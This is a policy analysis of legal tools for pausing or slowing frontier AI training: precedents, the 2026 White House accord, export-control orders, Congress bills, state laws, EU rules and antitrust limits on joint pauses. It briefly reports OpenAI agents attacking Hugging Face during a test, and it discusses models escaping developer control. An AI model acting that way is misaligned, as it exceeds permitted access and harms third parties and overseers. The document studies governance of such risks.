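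The US government could stop this research simply by withholding funding, because most of the scientists depended on public grants. It cannot stop AI developers this way, since their money comes from customers and investors. Biologists also compete, but usually for credit and much less often for billions of dollars. The exemptions are still a useful warning. If officials define a forbidden activity by its expected result, such as a more dangerous virus or a more capable model, they will spend much of the pause arguing about which projects the definition covers.

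### Planned and actual length

Most of these stops lasted more than a year. The influenza researchers planned to pause for 60 days but paused for 369. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, Peach Bottom stayed closed for two years, and the gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years. The market halt ends on time because trading resumes whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for AI models is therefore realistic only if it also ends by default. If work can resume only after a company fixes a serious problem and convinces a regulator, the precedents suggest allowing for a year or more. A stop that long probably has to apply to rival developers too.

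| Precedent | What starts it | Who decides | What it restricts | How outsiders check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX grounding | Evidence of a shared fault | FAA | Nearly all flights | Aircraft are visible and registered | FAA order after fixes and training |
| 737 MAX production cap | Serious manufacturing lapses | FAA | Aircraft built per month | Factory inspections | Stepwise increases after reviews |
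| Reactor safety limit | A reading beyond the limit | The licence, automatically | One reactor | Instruments, reports and inspectors | NRC permission |
| Clinical hold | Unreasonable risk or too little information | FDA | All or part of a trial | Safety reports | FDA permission |
| Market-wide halt | A 7%, 13% or 20% fall | The rule, automatically | All US stock trading | Public prices | 15 minutes, or the next trading day |
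| Prompt corrective action | Capital below fixed levels | Regulators, with limited discretion | Growth at first, later control of the bank | Accounts and examiners | New capital, or closure |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Scientists' concern | Scientists | Two kinds of experiment | Colleagues and journals | Agreed containment rules |
| Influenza pause | Two alarming studies | 39 researchers | Experiments that make H5N1 spread more easily | Colleagues and journals | Researchers' declaration, subject to national rules |
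| Gain-of-function pause | Laboratory accidents and public concern | US government | New federal funding | Review of grants | A new approval process |

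## What governments can order now

The FAA could ground an aircraft, and the NRC could close a reactor, because Congress had given them that power years earlier. No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom was written to give officials a comparable power to stop a company from training a frontier model because the model might be dangerous. These governments can demand some information, fine companies afterwards and, in some cases, cut off access to a finished model. A few older laws, meant for exports and wartime shortages, might give them more power.

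### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord describes four layers of checks that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

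1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems get fixed.

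The first layer applies during training, earlier than most laws on frontier AI. But the accord only lists what companies "should" do. It has no enforcer, no penalty for skipping the checks, and no clause about slowing down. The auditors report to the company's board, so a company could learn of a serious problem from all four layers and keep training without any government official knowing.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it might also have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers by breaking public promises, although the accord's use of "should" gives it little basis for a case. Judges also often consider an industry's accepted practices when they decide whether a company was careless. If the four layers become accepted practice, a company that left one out would find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

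The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Either view fits the text, which says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. A group like this can coordinate agencies, but it cannot give them powers that Congress has not granted.

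### Voluntary review before release

The administration's main procedure for examining frontier models is also voluntary. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

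According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the draft order allowed a longer review of 90 days, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears that the order would make American companies less competitive.

Developers can ask the government about models that are still in development, so officials may learn of a powerful model before it is finished, but they cannot use the order to delay it. The order also rules out using this section of it to require a licence for developing or releasing AI models. Even if the NSA's tests found that a model was extremely good at hacking, its developer could release it on schedule.

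The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review could miss a dangerous model if developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The review also focuses on hacking, so a model that greatly sped up AI research but was mediocre at cyberattacks might not qualify for it.

Outsiders also know little about how the review works. On 9 September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy makes sense for the hacking tests, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who gets access and what happens after a bad result.

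*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, makes a good case that the order still matters because it builds the government's capacity to evaluate frontier models. Congress could later make the review compulsory without creating the tests and finding the staff from scratch.

### Export controls

Ten days later, the government showed it could act much faster. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The reported deadline was 90 minutes (Daily Sabah, *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models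 for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The department was using export control law, which lets it require a licence before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners. Sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department can impose a requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a general rule. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter. Outsiders therefore could not judge the government's reasons.

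Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that the administration had created the licensing regime that its June order said it was not creating. That may be true in practice, but the order does not forbid such a regime. It says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise one, and it leaves the agencies' existing powers intact.

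Export controls could slow training indirectly. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and an order barring them from an unfinished model would disrupt the work. But American staff could carry on, and the company's chips would keep running. Export control law also exists mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals and enemies, so it would be an awkward basis for a slowdown prompted by other dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

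Anthropic objected that a narrow potential way around its safeguards did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. Applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", the company said in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The government can therefore take a model off the market within hours, but it has no published standard for when to do so or for what the developer must do to return it to the market.

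This may also weaken the voluntary review. A cyber lawyer quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would cooperate if it thought the government's tests were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. Showing officials a model early also gives them more time to find a reason to block it.

### Bills in Congress

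On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers.
- Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
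- They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Compulsory access would be a clear improvement on the June order, because no developer could opt out. However, 45 days before release is often late, since a company may already have used the model for its own research for months. The bill's effect on a slowdown would depend on the technical standards. The board could stop a company that lacked certain safeguards if it could require them during training, but not if the standards covered only finished products.

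Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the failure is little evidence of how many senators support the bill. Cruz said that the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wants federal standards to deal with the growing variety of state laws. These objections leave room for a compromise, such as a law that lets the board order a short hold but requires a judge to approve anything longer.

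Cruz is working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. OpenAI was the most supportive of the committee's bipartisan talks in September, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Another Republican, Josh Hawley, has called on national security grounds for compulsory testing before release.

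The Senate also blocked the AI Kill Switch bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. The power to switch off a running model would be valuable in an emergency like the Hugging Face attack, but a slowdown would also require the power to stop a company from starting its next training run.

A moratorium on new AI data centres would restrict the supply of compute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March, to last until Congress passes safeguards. Inspectors could enforce it easily, since nobody can hide the construction of a large data centre for long. But companies could keep training on the chips they already had, so the effect would be small at first and grow over several years. The moratorium would also restrict the compute that serves customers as much as the compute used for research.

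None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will expire. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new, Democratic-controlled Congress, but most bills will still need 60 of 100 Senate votes, and Trump could veto them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump remained opposed to regulation. A federal law is therefore most likely to pass if some Republicans help write it, so Cruz's talks with Klobuchar are important despite their slow progress.

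### The Defense Production Act

A president who wanted to slow AI development without waiting for Congress would probably look at the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure that the armed forces got the supplies they needed. Three of its powers could matter for AI:

- The president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders.
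- The president can allocate materials, services and facilities as needed for national defence.
- The government can demand information from companies about their industry.

President Biden used the information power in October 2023, in an executive order that required developers to report on the training of any model that used more than 10^26 calculations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one within days. A new order would give officials early warning of large training runs but no power to stop them.

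The allocation power is the only part of the act that might support a slowdown. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can require a company to stop or reduce production of something, or to switch a facility to another use. Read literally, these rules could cover an order to move chips from capability research to external inference or defence work, much like the AI Futures Project's minimum shares.

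The same rules make such an order difficult to defend. The department's policy is to allocate supplies only when national defence needs exceed supply and priority orders would either fail to solve the problem or badly disrupt the economy. The act sets a similar test for controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market. Chips are scarce enough that a president could plausibly argue the armed forces were short of compute. But if the real purpose was to slow AI down, a company would point that out in court.

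Lawyers have so far argued mostly about using the act for smaller demands than a halt to training. Critics of Biden's order said that Congress wrote it to help the government obtain supplies, not to regulate software. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's limits on military use, and lawyers disagreed about whether it could. The Supreme Court has said in recent years that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance, and stopping an industry's main research would surely be one.

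A short order tied to a specific defence need might survive a court challenge, but an order for a general slowdown lasting months probably would not. The president also could not simply claim an inherent emergency power. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return steel mills that the government had seized during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

The penalties are also old, and a wilful violation of an allocation order carries at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. However, a court can order the company to comply, and executives who ignored that order would face much harsher penalties. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so they would be an unreliable basis for a lasting slowdown.

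### State laws

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. These laws require companies to disclose what they are doing, but none gives officials the power to stop a training run.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

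The duty to follow a published framework could turn a company's promise into a weak stop rule. If OpenAI's framework under the law included its pledge to pause at the "critical" tier, California could penalise the company for continuing. The company could still rewrite the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban.

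In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. That is a long wait given how fast AI is improving, but the audits would produce much of the evidence needed to decide whether to slow development.

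The fines are tiny for the companies they target. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. A $1 million fine may embarrass such a company, but it would not make the company give up a training run that could put it ahead of its competitors.

State legislatures can impose stronger rules. California's SB 27, which would cap research compute, would regulate training directly. The main threat to these laws is the federal government. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against differing state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but Congress could override them, and the federal government can challenge them in court. If Congress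 overrode them in return for the accord's voluntary checks, developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

### State lawsuits

Florida and California have both sued OpenAI. California filed its suit on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

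In a lawsuit, a judge can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. In an emergency, the judge can issue a temporary order within about a day and a longer one within weeks, well before a trial. The state normally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm. If a company disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt of court and impose fines that grow every day until it complies.

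An injunction could in principle restrict training, internal use or release, a wider range than any of the regulators can cover. But it would probably be narrow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the natural remedy would be to ban such tests until the company could isolate its models properly. To stop training altogether, a state would have to show that the training itself was unlawful and that a milder order would not be enough.

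A court also decides only the case before it. An injunction against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to continue, and courts in two states could give OpenAI conflicting orders. A judge has no staff to evaluate models but could appoint an independent expert to report on whether the company was complying. Lawsuits are more useful for making companies pay for carelessness and exposing internal documents than for controlling the pace of development across all frontier developers.

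### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest explicit powers over frontier models of any law discussed here. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If a developer trains one with more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

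These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The delays that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 apply to high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and do not change these dates.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary by examining its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The process would probably take months,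 because the Commission has to gather evidence and hear the company's side.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the EU market does not let it stop the model's training. The act generally does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, and a model that a company uses only for its own research may never count as being on the market. An American developer could also delay its European release and continue as before everywhere else, losing some income but not slowing its research.

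A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 fills part of this gap. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The promise comes closer to a slowdown clause than anything in the White House accord. But each developer sets its own standard of acceptable risk, so it has much the same weakness as OpenAI's pledge.

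The UK has no law specifically for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement but cannot block them, even those from London-based Google DeepMind. British officials could therefore discover a danger before almost anyone else and currently have no legal means of stopping it. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and is seeking them through the proposed "Manchester Compact".

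### Promises or laws

The Trump administration thinks American companies lead the world partly because the government has not burdened them with rules. Its June fact sheet presents the government as a partner that should not "stifle" innovators, and Vance made a similar case when the companies signed the accord, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). When asked why the companies should regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise legislation.

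There are better arguments for voluntary commitments than the executives' character. The companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's September essay, whereas Congress can take years to pass a law. Promises are also easier to revise than laws when the technology changes, and a badly written law could require a useless test for a long time. Companies may share more with officials who cannot punish them. Voluntary arrangements are therefore a good way to try out audits and reporting.

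Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. His objection is especially strong for a slowdown, which could cost a company far more than an audit would. Amodei wants a legal power to block training for the same reason. The companies were asking for regulation in September, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), so the administration cannot easily claim to be protecting them from rules they all reject.

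The administration's conduct also weakens its case. When it became worried about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it sent a compulsory order instead of relying on the voluntary review it had announced ten days earlier. It used a law written for another purpose and did not publish its reasons. The realistic alternative to a new law is therefore a mixture of promises and sudden orders, which gives companies less certainty than a published procedure would. A short law could make the accord's four layers compulsory and keep most of its flexibility by letting an agency update the details.

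| Power | Who can act | Can it stop training? | Internal use and release | Speed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Only the companies | No | Companies promise to check both | No deadline | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No | Voluntary access before release | Up to 30 days | None |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Only indirectly, by excluding foreign staff | Can block foreigners' access to both | Hours | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
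| Defense Production Act: information | The president, through agencies | No | Can require reports | Days to issue an order | $10,000 and one year in prison |
| Defense Production Act: allocation | The president, through agencies | Possibly, for a defence shortage | Might redirect compute | Days, then probably a court challenge | $10,000 and one year in prison |
| Warner's bill (blocked) | AI Safety Board | Only if its standards covered training | Compulsory access before release | 45 days before release | Would depend on the final law |
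| California, New York and Illinois laws | State officials | No | Disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| State lawsuits | A judge | Possibly, for one company | Can restrict both | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Growing fines for contempt |
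| EU AI Act | European Commission | No | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Probably months | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK testing | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | No | Voluntary tests | By agreement | None |

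## Agreements between rival companies and competition law

No government can easily order a general slowdown today, so AI companies might try to agree on one themselves. Such an agreement would raise problems of trust and competition law.

### Why companies race

Suppose A and B are the only two frontier developers, and each chooses whether to slow down or race for the next year. The table shows how good each outcome is for A and then for B, counting both profit and safety. In the middle column, neither company learns what the other is doing until the year is over. In the last column, if one company slows down while the other races, the slower one finds out after three months and starts racing too.

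| Choices | Cheating stays hidden | Cheating comes out after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 5, 0 | 2, 0.75 |
| A slows down, B races | 0, 5 | 0.75, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If cheating stays hidden, A does better by racing, no matter what B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

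If cheating is discovered after three months, A has an advantage for those months and then spends the other nine months of the year in an ordinary race. Its average is (3 × 5 + 9 × 1)/12, or 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its word. A promise to slow down if the other company does is now stable, because neither gains by breaking it. But racing is stable too, so each company needs some confidence that the other will slow down. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that B will.

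The promise holds only under certain conditions:

- **Compliance is visible.** Cheating pays again if it stays hidden for more than six months.
- **An early breach gains little.** Even if cheating comes out after three months, it pays if the secret lead is worth more than 9 instead of 5. That could happen if AI speeds up its own development, because a small lead might then keep growing.
- **Few companies matter.** Suppose one racing rival does A as much harm as several, and each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of slowing down. With three rivals, the chance that all of them slow down is 51 percent, so A should too. With eight it is 17 percent, and A should race.

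A known end date also weakens the promise. A company that starts racing in the last three months knows its rivals will not find out in time to respond, and rivals who expect this may start even earlier. Lifting the limits in stages would make a last-minute breach less valuable.

Anthropic made a conditional promise of this kind in June, when it said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. Felstead quotes the statement's requirement that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stop under the same conditions. OpenAI's charter contains an older and more unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter does not define "safety-conscious" or "close", so a rival could hardly rely on the promise.

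### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall under this per se rule too. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a joint pause in developing or releasing models could count as an agreement to limit output, although courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar.

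Good intentions may not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on outsiders. The difference in severity is real, but the difference in who bears the risk is less convincing, since people who cross a badly designed bridge aren't parties to the engineer's contract either.

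The penalties are large enough to concern any company. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. If a court found that a six-month delay had cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month each, their losses would total $240 million and the damages $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one of the companies.

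### Information, standards and timing

Sharing safety information carries the least risk under competition law. Researchers who warn a competitor about a new attack on AI models do not limit what anyone sells. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The risk rises if companies exchange release dates or plans for buying compute, because they could use this information to coordinate commercially.

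Fear of antitrust law seems to discourage even fairly safe conversations. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had discussed how to identify distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their models' outputs. Antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

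Common safety standards are somewhat riskier. Courts normally apply the rule of reason to them, but a standard can keep small competitors out of the market or hide a limit on output. If every model must pass a certain test, each company is still free to pass it as fast as it can. But if the companies choose a test they know nobody can pass for a year, they have in effect agreed to a delay.

An open agreement on timing, such as a promise that nobody will train a larger model before June, carries the most legal risk, but it is also what a slowdown most needs. Felstead points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

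Coordinating through a third party may slightly reduce the antitrust risk. Alaga and Schuett guessed that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem, though they said they were not antitrust experts. Felstead finds a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement between companies, but notes that one company's failed test would still stop its competitors' work. US courts can also treat separate contracts with the same third party as a single conspiracy if each company signs on the understanding that the others will.

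### The European Union

EU law specifically prohibits anticompetitive agreements that limit production or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers were avoiding a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would be slowing down to make time for one, but the case shows that an agreement to slow technology can be illegal even without price fixing.

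A joint pause might be easier to defend in the EU than in the United States. EU law allows an agreement if the companies prove that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, includes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves enough competition in place. The last two conditions favour a short, narrow pause over an open-ended one. Permission from the US government would not protect the companies from EU fines, which can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

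### Guidance and review letters

The quickest help would come from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes new guidelines that would commit the agencies to judging good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

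A company can also describe a specific plan and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. A reply often takes months, but in March 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests related to the pandemic within seven days. They could do the same for an AI emergency.

Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Experience with cybersecurity suggests that companies would want more protection. In April 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but companies were still nervous, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

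### A statutory exemption

Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research. The Act requires courts to judge such research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026 by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI systems. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. The bill covers risks such as weapons development, loss of human control and theft by China. It also covers self-improving AI if it creates a substantial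 risk of one of the other harms. It would not cover a slowdown meant to protect jobs.

The bill requires notice but not approval, and sets no maximum length for a delay. It also keeps the notices secret, so the public might not know that a slowdown had begun. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting China catch up.

If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action served another purpose. This would deter abuse, but a cautious company might still hesitate to join a pause that also saved it money. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price fixing and market allocation among the practices that would stay illegal. But the clause in the bill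 that names these practices applies only to sharing information and assistance, so excluding them from agreed delays would depend on the purpose test. Congress could easily fix this by extending the clause to cover delays.

An earlier version, set out in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have required notice to the FTC as well and let the FTC go to court. Restoring that role would provide a second check if the Justice Department were too friendly to the companies. In September, Gold (2026) reported an attempt to attach an exemption to must-pass defence legislation in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

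### An order to each company

A law that orders each company to slow down avoids the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. California's SB 27 would work this way. The companies could lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

Encouragement from officials does not exempt an agreement between rivals from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise prices. The September letter from New York, which urged developers to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, therefore gives them no legal protection if they do.

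### Section 708 agreements

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which is separate from the act's compulsory powers, already lets competitors make agreements that would normally break antitrust law. The procedure has several steps:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
2. The attorney general consults the FTC and approves talks with the companies.
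3. Officials and companies draft the agreement in meetings that the government announces, chairs and records.
4. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose.
5. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor the agreement, which expires after five years unless officials renew it.

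Following an approved agreement protects a company much better than a review letter does. The company has a defence against federal antitrust cases and similar state ones, including private lawsuits, if it can prove that it stayed within the agreement. It loses the defence if it acted in order to break antitrust law.

The US government has used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to plan military shipping and, in 2020, to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. In April 2026 the Justice Department approved an updated agreement among nuclear fuel companies, according to the department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement*. Section 708 is in force and, unlike most of the act, has no expiry date.

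All these agreements aimed to increase supplies or get them where they were needed, whereas a slowdown would hold back AI development. But the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could argue that it covers the threat from AI able to take over computer networks. Section 708 is probably the best route that needs no new law, though it needs a willing administration and no company has to join.

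### Is the law really the obstacle?

David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing might be a sign of an "election-season psyop" (Berkowitz). He is right that competition law does not stop them, since a company that decides by itself to slow down has made no agreement with a rival. Altman seemed to concede this when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News).

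In the payoff table, a company that slows down alone gets the worst outcome if its rival races. Amodei claims only that "some forms of coordination" are legally difficult and need government support, which is a narrower claim than Sacks implies. This legal difficulty is a good reason for a company to want help with a longer delay, but it doesn't excuse the company from taking the precautions it can manage by itself.

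Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers. The chief executives' public posts look like weak evidence of an agreement, because they named no dates or limits, and courts require more than similar behaviour. An offer to delay a model by three months if a competitor did the same would be riskier, because the FTC has treated public invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted.

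Specialists disagree about how much the law needs to change. Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, who helped develop the exemption bill, write in Just Security that antitrust fears are a central reason companies don't cooperate more on AI risks. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told the agencies that collaboration on AI can be good for competition, and said they should ask whether a collaboration restricts output or suppresses innovation. That test would favor shared research but not a pause, which restricts output by design. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and want to structure safety talks without an exemption.

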